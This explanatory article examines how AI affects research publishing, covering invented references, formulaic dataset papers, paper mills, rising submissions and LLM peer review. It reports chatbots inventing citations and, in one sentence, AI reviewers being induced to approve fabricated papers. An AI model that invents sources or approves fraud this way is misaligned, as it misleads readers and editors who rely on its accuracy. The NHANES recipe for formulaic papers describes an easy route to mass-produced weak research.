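Authors who cite invented works tend to be less experienced. Zhao and colleagues compared papers with unmatched references to others from the same field and period, and counted how many papers each last author had published by 2022. After allowing for ordinary errors, they estimate that when a paper had invented references, its last author had 62% fewer earlier papers on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN, and only 27% fewer in PubMed Central. People who wrote alone or in small teams also cited invented works more often. An inexperienced author is less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar, and a small team has fewer people to check the list.

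By 2025 these authors had largely caught up with the others in output. Their output had grown 1.9 times as much as the comparison group's on arXiv and 3.1 times as much on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues fear that LLMs are helping a fringe of inexperienced or careless researchers produce many inaccurate papers. Part of the growth in output may come from how the team chose the groups, because someone who posts ten papers in a year has more chances to include an invented reference than someone who posts one.

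When an invented reference credits a real scientist, it tends to be someone already prominent. The names in invented references were less likely than those in real ones to belong to an identifiable scientist, but the scientists who could be identified had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those credited in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. This is expected from a system that picks likely names, since the training text mentions prominent researchers most often.

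An invented work does little for its supposed author unless a database counts the citation. The real references in the same papers matter more, and Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that these also go disproportionately to prominent authors. If LLMs suggested many of these real references, they may be shifting credit even in reference lists that contain no errors.

### What gets past moderators and reviewers

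Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. But moderators accept most submissions and do not check reference lists, so an estimated 78.8% of invented references still passed moderation.

Journals removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The figure may be somewhat high, because some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, and authors have no reason to remove those.

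NeurIPS assigned three to five reviewers to each paper, and they still missed a reference that listed "Firstname Lastname" as an author. Ansari attributes such misses to busy reviewers making quick checks, such as whether the title sounds right for the field, a name looks familiar, or the link opens a real paper. An invented reference often passes several of these checks because the model has produced the kind of title and names that reviewers expect.

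Software can look up references, but it raises many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references from three documents, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the 33 with problems. At RefChecker's rate, a paper with 30 sound references would get about 15 warnings. The test was small, but it shows why a person has to check each flagged reference before anyone accuses an author.

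### Why the *Lancet* audit found so many fewer

In May 2026 Topaz and his colleagues published an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers in *The Lancet*. Topaz told 林 that he began the work after a chatbot added a non-existent reference to a commentary he was writing. He had checked the references himself, but the journal's editor questioned this one.

One in 2,828 PubMed-indexed papers cited a non-existent work in 2023, one in 458 did in 2025, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The analysis found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these papers.

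Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive is far higher. Papers in PubMed Central have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. That is more than 20 times the 56.9 per 10,000 that Topaz's team found in early 2026, even though Zhao and colleagues' estimate is for an earlier date.

Much of the gap probably comes from references that Topaz's team did not check. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, the team checked only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number or a DOI, a permanent code that publishers assign to articles. According to Badalova and Mayr, the team looked up each identifier, compared the record with the reference, and searched for the title elsewhere if the two didn't match. This method misses invented references whose identifiers are missing or don't work. One reader commented on Retraction Watch's article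 that a 2025 materials science paper had nine apparently invented references, some by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", with DOIs that didn't work. The audit would have skipped them even if it had covered the journal.

The unchecked references, about 23% of the total, are numerous enough to account for the difference. If they included every invented reference in Zhao and colleagues' estimate, about 1.2% of them would be invented. But they may not explain all of it. About a third of Ansari's NeurIPS references had a working link or identifier for an unrelated paper, and if the same were true in biomedicine, Topaz's team should have found more than it did. The team also screened cautiously and, as Practical Neurology notes, estimated how many of its flagged references were invented but not how many invented references it had missed. Some of the unmatched references in Zhao and colleagues' count may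 also be real.

Counts that people have checked by hand help to show which estimate is closer. Sakai and colleagues searched 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They looked for references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences' own archive but matched no title in the databases, and then checked the suspicious ones themselves. They found papers with at least one invented reference in these numbers:

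- 20 papers in 2024, or 0.28% of that year's total
- 275 papers in 2025, or 2.59%
- 154 of the 2025 papers were from EMNLP, the latest of the conferences, where they made up 3.7%

The organisers of ACL 2026 found references to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers during their final checks, according to Badalova and Mayr. GPTZero scanned 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers and found such references in 53 of them, or about 1%.

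These hand-checked counts are minimums, and all the 2025 figures are well above Topaz's 0.22% (one paper in 458). The EMNLP figure is close to the 3.6-point rise that Zhao and colleagues found on arXiv. Because computer scientists use LLMs more than most researchers, the EMNLP figure supports the arXiv estimate better than it supports the biomedical one. Topaz's figures are best treated as a minimum for medicine and good evidence that the problem there is growing quickly.

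### What an invented reference proves about the paper

An invented reference proves that no author properly checked that entry. It does not prove that a model wrote it, because an author may have copied it from Google Scholar or imported it with reference-management software. The authors may also have read the source they meant to cite, as the PNAS authors may have done with every paper whose number they gave to Copilot.

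An invented reference should make a reader more suspicious of the rest of the list. Authors who accepted one suggestion from a model without checking it probably accepted others, and some of those may be real papers that do not support the claim. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones. Nobody can yet reliably detect the first kind, because the checker has to understand both the citing paper and the cited one.

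An invented reference is weaker evidence about a paper's results. Manuscripts that arXiv rejected had more invented references, so they tend to occur together with poor research. But most invented references are in papers that moderators accepted, and Sakai and colleagues point out that the affected conference papers were accepted for their substantive contributions. Someone may run an experiment carefully and then use a chatbot to fill in the background section.

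How much a non-existent reference matters depends on what it is cited for. If our three researchers cite one for the statement that many people have tried to sort medical images automatically, the statement is still true, and deleting the reference would not change their findings. But if they cite one for the score of the best rival method, and their main claim is that they beat that score, the reference is in effect invented data, because the score may never have been achieved.

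Editors disagree about whether to retract a paper with an invented reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argued in *The Lancet* that it should be retracted, since authors are responsible for everything in their paper. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how the reference supports the results. Topaz broadly agrees with Resnik. He noted that 91% of the affected papers in his audit had only one or two invented references, and thinks many of these were honest mistakes.

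Ansari rejects the view that such errors are harmless. A reference with a misspelled name still leads to the source, but an invented reference is a false claim about the evidence and wastes the time of anyone who looks for it. That is a good reason to correct every case but not to retract every paper, since a correction also removes the false claim. Retraction may deter careless authors, as Bauchner and Rivara hope, but it would also remove sound results that other researchers could use.

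The case for retraction is stronger for review articles, which summarise earlier studies and often have no data of their own. Topaz's team found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Clinical guidelines draw on reviews, so an invented reference in a review may affect patients even if nobody used a chatbot to write the guideline.

Large numbers of invented references are a much worse sign than one or two. In one 2025 cancer paper, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz's team checked were invented. Topaz also told 林 about a journal that published 11 papers in a year with the same two names among the authors. The papers covered several unrelated fields and contained 15 invented references in total. Careless use of a chatbot could explain the references, but not why the same two people worked in all these fields. This pattern gives an editor reason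 to investigate whether the authors did the research at all.

A reference list without errors is weak evidence of careful work. Authors can now run their lists through a checker before they submit, and journals have begun to penalise those who don't. With a checker, an author can remove every invented reference without reading any of the remaining papers.

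## Thin, formulaic and fraudulent papers

A paper can have a perfect reference list and still be worthless. Critics often call such papers "slop" if they suspect that AI helped to write them, but the word runs together four faults:

- A false paper makes a claim that is wrong.
- A fabricated paper reports data or experiments that never existed.
- A trivial paper adds too little to repay the time it takes to read.
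- A redundant paper repeats a published result without adding new evidence.

A paper can have one of these faults without the others. Suppose our three researchers honestly report that their method beats its rivals, but they were just lucky with their test images. Their claim is false, but they did the work, the idea is new and the result would matter if true. A chemist who invents measurements to support a new theory that later turns out to be right has written a fabricated paper with a true conclusion. A correct proof of a theorem that nobody wants is only trivial, and the sixth paper to report a sound result from the same data is only redundant.

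None of these faults requires AI. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, a review of research on a type of brain haemorrhage, classed 243 of 608 articles as problematic. Some of these shared images, or parts of images, with other papers. An author can reuse an image by mistake, but reuse is also an old way to fake an experiment. Using AI doesn't guarantee any of the faults either. For example, OpenAI's AI-made proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory is correct, new and important.

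AI makes all four faults easier to commit. One researcher took 54 seconds to create a paper about an experiment he had never performed, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). A paper can also have several of these faults, as many by FARS did. The FARS papers scored worst on contribution and often drew integrity flags.

Each fault calls for a different check. An editor can find a redundant paper by searching the literature, but usually needs the raw data to spot a fabricated one. Recognising a trivial paper takes someone who knows the field. A false paper may pass all these checks, and the error may surface only when somebody repeats the study on new data.

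### How to write a formulaic paper

Authors can now mass-produce one kind of paper from real data. They often use the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), for which the US government interviews and examines around 10,000 people in each two-year round. Anyone can download the results, and free software fetches and organises them. The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose one exposure, meaning something that might affect health, such as vitamin C intake.
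2. Choose one outcome, such as depression.
3. Run a standard test of whether the two go together, usually after adjusting for age, sex, smoking and education.
4. If they do, write up the association using the same template as last time.

The author can then change the exposure or the outcome and start again, or swap the two. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes one paper that treated a marker of inflammation as a predictor of gum disease and another that treated the same marker as the outcome.

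A search for NHANES papers that linked a single factor to a health condition found 341, in 147 journals. Journals published an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in about the first nine months of 2024. The search was deliberately narrow, so it probably missed many similar papers.

ChatGPT cannot explain the first jump, because it was released too late in 2022 to affect most of that year's papers. The growth may have started with the free software or with businesses that had learned the formula, though LLMs could have sped it up later.

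### Why many tests produce false findings

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If a team tests 100 pairs of exposures and outcomes that have no real connection, about five pairs (100 × 0.05) will pass the test anyway. If the team writes papers only about those pairs, readers will see about five papers reporting false findings and won't know about the other tests.

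If we add ten pairs that really are connected and the test detects eight of them, readers will see 13 papers, of which five, or 38%, are false. Each author may have tested only one pair and reported the result honestly, so readers can't detect the problem from any single paper.

The latest NHANES round with available data has more than 700 variables, which make about 245,000 possible pairs. If no pair were truly related, about 12,000 would still be statistically significant at the 5% level. Researchers can also choose which years or age groups to analyse. If they test five separate groups and there is no real effect in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

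Suchak and colleagues checked 14 papers on one index of inflammation and found that ten used only part of the available data. Two of the papers linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although NHANES had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. The researchers may have had good reasons for limiting their data, but a reader cannot tell whether they tried other periods first.

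Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. Suchak and colleagues applied such a correction to 28 papers that each linked depression to a different factor, such as muscle mass, blood cadmium or poor dental health. Only 13 findings remained significant. Findings survived the correction if chance would produce them up to 0.2% of the time, but not at 0.8%, which would easily pass the usual 5% test.

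The 15 that failed may still be true, and statisticians could disagree about whether 28 is the right number of tests to correct for. But the calculation counts only the published papers. If authors also ran tests that found nothing and did not publish them, the correction should have been stricter.

A link can also mislead when a third factor affects both variables. In NHANES, people with low vitamin D are more likely to be depressed. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, cite a more careful analysis in which this link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and reliable access to enough food. People who struggle to afford good food may be both short of vitamin D and depressed, without one causing the other. Correcting for the number of tests may not remove such a link, because low vitamin D and depression really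 do occur together.

### Half the papers on nine datasets

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern across 36 health and biomedical datasets in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*. They counted the papers from 2014 to 2025 that named each dataset in the title or abstract. Like the researchers who counted excess words, they compared recent figures with a projection of the earlier trend.

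They projected the counts with ARIMA, a standard forecasting method that predicts a count from its recent values, its recent changes and the errors in earlier predictions. They fitted it to the counts up to 2022 and forecast 2023 to 2025. A dataset stood out if its 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% range.

They excluded five datasets, four because too few papers used them and one because it had opened to researchers too recently. Nine of the remaining 31 stood out. By the arithmetic above, fewer than one of the 31 should do so by luck, if the forecast ranges are about right. The nine datasets had 23,005 papers in total in 2025, three times as many as in 2022. The forecast was about 11,400, so the excess was 11,577, or about half of the year's papers.

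Titles became more alike too. There were 17 times as many papers using CDC WONDER, a US government database that includes death records, in 2025 as in 2022, and 69% of the 2025 titles contained the word "trends", up from 20%. Spick and colleagues compared these papers with papers on genomics, where scientists had already tightened their standards after an earlier wave of implausible results. The number of genomics papers grew by a factor of 1.4, and their titles hardly changed.

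Authors at Chinese institutions accounted for most of the growth, and their share of the papers rose from 27% to 45%. But the fastest growth on two of the datasets came from elsewhere. The number of CDC WONDER papers with a last author in Pakistan rose from one to 553, and US medical schools drove the increase in papers using TriNetX, a network of hospital records.

The excess is not a count of bad papers. Spick and colleagues did not read the papers one by one, and they acknowledge that some growth had good causes, such as new data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The forecast is also rough because it is based on nine years of counts. But some of the papers within the forecast were probably also formulaic, since the recipe is older than ChatGPT.

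Such papers can do harm even when they look dull. One of the nine datasets, FAERS, collects reports of suspected side effects that doctors and patients send to the US Food and Drug Administration. Reporting is voluntary, so the data cannot show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. A stream of papers that treat these reports as findings could scare patients away from a safe drug or hide the risks of a dangerous one.

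It is sometimes hard to tell whether a formulaic paper contains anything new. The Global Burden of Disease study publishes large tables of estimates, and *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* raises the question of how original it is to republish extracts from them. Spick and colleagues suggest that scientists could treat any simple association in an open dataset as, in effect, already available online. That seems reasonable for an association that anyone can test in minutes, though an expert with a good reason to test it might still have something to say about it.

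### The same result six times

In a single year, journals published six papers on the link between chronic kidney disease and the same measure of diet and lifestyle, all using data from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). Maupin and colleagues found 411 redundant papers like these from 2021 to July 2025, covering 156 such pairings. There were 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. In 67 cases, a journal published a paper on a pairing it had already covered.

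Six analyses of the same survey do little to ease the long-standing shortage of replications, because a replication tests a claim on new data. They are closer to one piece of evidence counted six times, although those that include later rounds do add some new participants. The repetition misleads readers who judge a claim by how many papers support it. Three papers that reported the simple link between vitamin D and depression had 30 citations between them, while the analysis that explained the link away had two.

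Some of the authors may not have known about each other, since they often submitted their papers at about the same time. Maupin and colleagues also tested whether someone could produce duplicates on purpose. They had LLMs paraphrase published papers and changed the numbers to fit an imaginary group of participants. They made three papers this way, each in about two hours, and ran them through iThenticate, software many publishers use to detect plagiarism. It found no more than 5% overlap with any one source, which publishers do not usually treat as a warning sign. The test shows that LLMs make this kind of fraud easy, but not how many of the 411 authors used one.

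### Paper mills

A paper mill sells low-quality or fabricated manuscripts, or places on their author lists, to people who need publications. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) lists students, scientists and physicians among the customers. A hospital may require doctors to publish before promotion but give them no time for research, so even an expensive fake can seem worth buying.

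Paper mills existed before ChatGPT, and investigators have traditionally caught their papers through reused images and odd phrases left by software that swaps in synonyms to hide copying. Spick and colleagues say that formulaic dataset papers rarely contain these odd phrases. A mill that uses NHANES also doesn't need to invent data, so a reviewer who asks for the data and reruns the analysis may get exactly the published result.

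Sabel and colleagues say that mills now use AI to produce papers on a large scale. This is very likely, since LLMs do cheaply what mills used to pay people to do. But nobody has reliable figures for how many papers mills produce or how many of those an LLM wrote. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues point out in *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, a case study of CDC WONDER, that mills also differ in what they sell and to whom.

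An outsider usually sees only the finished paper, and one sold by a business looks much the same as one a medical student wrote with a chatbot. Spick and colleagues say they cannot tell these apart. They did find that the number of papers departed from its trend at different times for different datasets. Papers using NHANES took off in 2023 and those using FAERS in 2024, while those using CDC WONDER and TriNetX had their largest acceleration in 2025. This would fit either mills that discover one dataset after another or individuals who copy a successful template from a published paper. Suchak and colleagues also decline to attribute any particular paper to a mill.

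Individuals can produce large numbers of publications. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* describes a surge in letters to medical journals, which are short comments on other people's articles that count as publications on a CV. The number of authors who published ten or more letters in their debut year rose by 376% after generative AI became popular. Some wrote dozens or hundreds within months, on subjects as far apart as tropical medicine and neurosurgery.

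### How fast submissions are growing

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. In October 2026 submissions reached 42,152, a new record, despite a cap on each author that began that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

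Conferences and journals have had similar growth. Submissions to NeurIPS rose by 75% from 2023 to 2025. Submissions to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* tripled in a year, and many people sent in four to six papers within a week or two, according to *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026).

News reports often cite a 42% rise in submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* since ChatGPT's release, a figure that comes from the journal's own editors. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared January 2022 to November 2023 with January 2024 to November 2025, so the earlier period includes a full year in which authors could already use ChatGPT. By comparison, the COVID-19 pandemic brought a 20% rise.

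They ran the abstracts through Pangram, an AI detector that gives each text a score from 0% for human writing to 100% for AI writing. These were the results for first submissions after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
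| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Authors who used AI lightly did as well as those who used little or none. Authors whose abstracts were mostly AI-written were invited to revise, the usual route to publication, about a quarter as often. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, the AI score no longer made a detectable difference to the editors' decisions. People who rely heavily on AI may be those who would have written weaker papers anyway.

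### How much of the growth comes from AI

Submissions were growing long before LLMs. Leading economics journals received substantially more between 1990 and 2012, as the number of researchers grew and universities rewarded publication. arXiv's submissions grew by about 9.6% a year from 2016 to 2024. At that rate it would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, so the earlier trend accounts for only about a fifth of the increase since 2024.

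AI probably caused much of the rest, but other factors contributed. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a researcher who writes about open science. Some of that growth must come from people moving into a booming field. Resubmission also adds to the count at conferences. If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers and researchers keep submitting the rejected ones to similar conferences until they are accepted, each paper gets submitted four times on average.

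Gartenberg and colleagues argue that AI accounts for nearly all the growth at *Organization Science*, because submissions with little or no AI writing fell while the other groups grew. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same pattern could appear even if AI caused none of the growth. For example, a journal's submissions might rise from 100 a month to 142, of which 60 use no AI and 82 do. Forty of the 82 may come from authors who would have submitted anyway and now write with a chatbot. The other 42 could come from growth in the field, if the new authors all happen to use chatbots.

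Their comparison of business schools is more persuasive. Many schools reward staff for publishing in a list of 24 journals that the University of Texas at Dallas launched in 2005. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools whose output in those journals rose sharply after the launch and matched them with 48 that had previously published about as much but did not respond that way. After ChatGPT appeared, submissions from the first group grew more, and the growth was in the AI-assisted categories. The long-standing rewards can explain why some schools used the new tools more, though they cannot explain the timing on their own. Gartenberg and colleagues caution that their measure of the schools' incentives is noisy.

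An increase in papers does not necessarily mean a decline in quality. Avasthi argues that AI tools let a scientist get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions. Gault (2026) reports for 404 Media that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames the low-quality papers on a relatively small proportion of authors who submit large numbers of them. Both could be right, since a few prolific authors can burden moderators while many others work somewhat faster.

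Editors are also unsure of AI's role. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an account of an editors' panel, one editor called AI a probable contributor to his journals' growth. Another had seen more incoherent or unsuitable papers and now rejects them faster, but could not tell whether AI was the cause.

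## AI as a peer reviewer

ICML received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026). More submissions mean more reviewing work, and both conference organisers and reviewers have turned to LLMs for help. A conference can have a model comment on a human's review before the authors see it, or send authors a labelled, model-written review alongside the human ones. In both cases the organisers choose and test the model and know what it does. But a reviewer can also privately give the paper to a chatbot and submit the answer as their own, so the authors believe an expert has read their work when perhaps nobody has.

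### Feedback on a human's review

Authors often complain about reviews too vague to act on, such as a bare "not novel". Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe a system they tried at ICLR 2025 that comments on the review, not on the paper. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, it went through these steps:

1. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 separately read the paper and the review. Each picked out comments that were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper, and suggested how to improve them.
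2. A third copy merged the two lists.
3. A fourth removed suggestions that were wrong, unclear or petty.
4. A fifth put each remaining suggestion next to the comment it concerned.
5. Automated tests checked, among other things, that the suggestions were constructive and did more than repeat the reviewer's words. If the feedback failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it posted nothing.

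One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The feedback pointed to results for Llama 2 in one of the paper's tables, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Processing a review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and authors and other reviewers never saw it.

Thakkar and colleagues randomly split the papers into thirds and assigned the AI system to comment on none of the reviews in one third, half in another and all in the last. This selected 22,467 reviews, of which 18,946 received feedback. Most of the rest didn't need any. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Because the selection was random, the feedback almost certainly caused most of that difference.

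How much the reviews improved is less clear. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times. These reviewers had all adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result shows that following the advice helps. But reviewers overall adopted fewer than a fifth of the suggestions, and selected reviews grew by only 14 words more on average than those in the control group.

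The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A large effect would have been surprising, because the system mostly helped reviewers explain opinions they already held. Thakkar and colleagues had designed it not to propose new criticisms. It could tell reviewers that they had misread the paper only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage, so it rarely did.

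Giving reviewers AI feedback on their reviews is the least controversial way to use AI in reviewing, though not everyone likes it. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers involved in one such programme, and found tensions over who is responsible for a review that a model has helped to shape. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a similar tool that flags possible problems in reviews, and warns that a review it does not flag may still be poor. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, a Google tool gave authors feedback on about 4,500 papers. ICML did not share this feedback with reviewers, and it played no part in the decisions.

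### An official AI review at AAAI-26

For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, gave every main-track paper that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review in the first round, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation. AAAI told reviewers that the AI reviews would not replace any human reviewers and that only people would decide which papers advanced to the second round.

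Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how the system produced each review:

1. **Preparation.** Software brought all images to the same resolution and converted the PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables. The model received both versions, with guidance on when to rely on each.
2. **Story.** The model looked for weaknesses in how the paper defines its problem and builds its argument.
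3. **Presentation.** It looked for unclear writing and figures.
4. **Evaluations.** It judged whether the experiments were sufficient, and could run Python code to test its suspicions.
5. **Correctness.** It checked the mathematics and algorithms, again with the option of running code.
6. **Significance.** It searched the web for related work, under instructions to cite only work published at relevant venues.
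7. **Draft.** It combined its findings into a review with a synopsis, a summary, strengths, weaknesses and references.
8. **Self-critique.** It checked the draft for unsupported claims, missing details and contradictions with the paper, and then revised it.
9. **Quality check.** A separate automated critic looked for problems such as a review that revealed the authors' names, and a person inspected its critical judgments.

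Each review stage also received the instructions and results of earlier stages. The team ran the stages on 30% of the papers first and inspected the results before processing the rest. The system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each, and OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost.

To test whether the stages helped, Biswas and colleagues had an LLM insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. A review from a single prompt caught 43% of the errors, and the full system caught 64%. These rates may not carry over to real mistakes, since a model both inserted the errors and judged whether a review had caught them. The test also did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything as an error would have scored well.

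Biswas and colleagues then invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews, human or AI, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about them on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria. These were the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages:

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
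| Raising points the reader had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Containing technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Of those who rated an AI review, 53.9% found it useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found something a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper.

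All 5,834 responses were voluntary, so people with strong feelings about AI reviews may have been more likely to answer. Only 575 came from authors rating an AI review, so at most one in 40 AI reviews had a rating from an author. Authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, with committee members supplying the rest. If authors are harsher judges in general, this would make human reviews look worse. But it can't fully explain the preference for AI reviews, because that preference was stronger among authors alone than among committee members.

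Authors whose papers were rejected had another reason to favour the AI review, because the survey arrived with the rejection and only the human reviewers had scored their paper. Biswas and colleagues checked for this and found that authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough. The results are therefore decent evidence that many authors liked the AI reviews, but weaker evidence that the reviews were right, because authors may not know which criticisms of their own work are fair.

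### Checking the work and judging its novelty

The AAAI system caught 76% of the planted errors of correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance, meaning how it relates to earlier work and why it matters. The significance stage on its own had caught 53%, so the final review left out some errors the model had already found. In their written comments, respondents most often complained that AI reviews misjudged a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

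The case for AI reviewers is stronger when it comes to checking papers for errors, partly because human reviewers do so little of it. Kim, Deng and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews noted a flaw that researchers had planted. A model does not tire partway through a long paper, and it can run the submitted code, which human reviewers rarely do.

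The most careful comparison so far, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), covers the natural sciences. Earlier tests, such as the one Lu and colleagues gave their Automated Reviewer, mostly measured whether a model reached the same verdict as people. But two reviewers can both recommend rejection for different reasons, one of which is wrong. Kim, Yoon and colleagues therefore split the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each one was correct, important and supported.

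The best human reviewer of each paper made correct criticisms 92.3% of the time, and the worst 79.1%. The three AI reviewers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, were correct between 81.9% and 86.2% of the time, so an author could expect about one in six of their criticisms to be wrong. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms mattered more. Of all GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the best human's.

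Part of that advantage may come from the rules of the comparison, which limited the models to five criticisms per paper but let humans make as many as they liked. One human made 72. A reviewer who lists every typo will have a lower share of significant points than one who has to choose five. All 82 papers also ended up in good journals, so the study shows little about how well the models recognise a bad paper. But these models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

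The evidence on novelty is less favourable. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that LLMs focused on technical validity and seldom criticised a paper for lack of novelty, while human experts spread their attention more evenly. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a newer comparison that included GPT-5.1, also found that humans were more critical of novelty. Results varied by system in *PRISM* (2026), where one AI reviewing system called the contribution novel in 83% of its claims about novelty and another in only 41%, compared with 62% for human reviewers.

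*PRISM* offers a partial explanation. The favourable claim, that an idea is new, is easier to support because a reviewer only has to search and find nothing similar. To show that the idea is old, they have to find an earlier paper that contains it. This is also true of human reviewers, but a specialist may remember an earlier paper that a search misses because it uses another name for the method.

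Deciding whether a new idea is worth having is harder still, because the answer isn't in the paper or in any other paper. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, while GPT-4o was not. The comparison favours the humans, since people supplied both the ratings and the decisions, and GPT-4o is far behind current models. People are not reliable judges of novelty either. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues also cite, randomly assigned evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

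For now, a sensible division of labour is to have models look for errors and leave judgments of novelty and importance to people. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is taking roughly this approach. It tested how well several AI reviewers could judge whether a paper's claims are sound, and is now deploying one of them to do this.

A panel made up entirely of AI reviewers would be a poor substitute for a human one. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in about 21% of the pairs they compared, against about 3% for two humans. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the places that the human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms. Replacing one of three human reviewers with a model reduced diversity only slightly. If every reviewer were a model, a mistake that one of them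 missed would be more likely to get past them all. Liu and colleagues report that researchers have also got AI reviewers to approve fabricated papers.

### Rules for reviewers

A reviewer who privately uses a chatbot creates two problems that an official AI review avoids. The manuscript is confidential, and a chatbot company may store it or train on it. The editor also gives the review the weight of an expert's opinion. Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed the rules that conferences and journals set for reviewers in 2025 and 2026, and sorted them into four types:

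- Some conferences ban LLMs entirely. These include CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026, two leading conferences on computer vision.
- Many venues allow help with language only, such as correcting grammar. *Nature* and PNAS are among them.
- Others also allow help with understanding. NeurIPS 2025 let reviewers ask a model to explain concepts, and ACL Rolling Review permits tools that help to check proofs.
- A few, including ICLR 2026, do not forbid particular uses but require reviewers to disclose them and take responsibility for the result.

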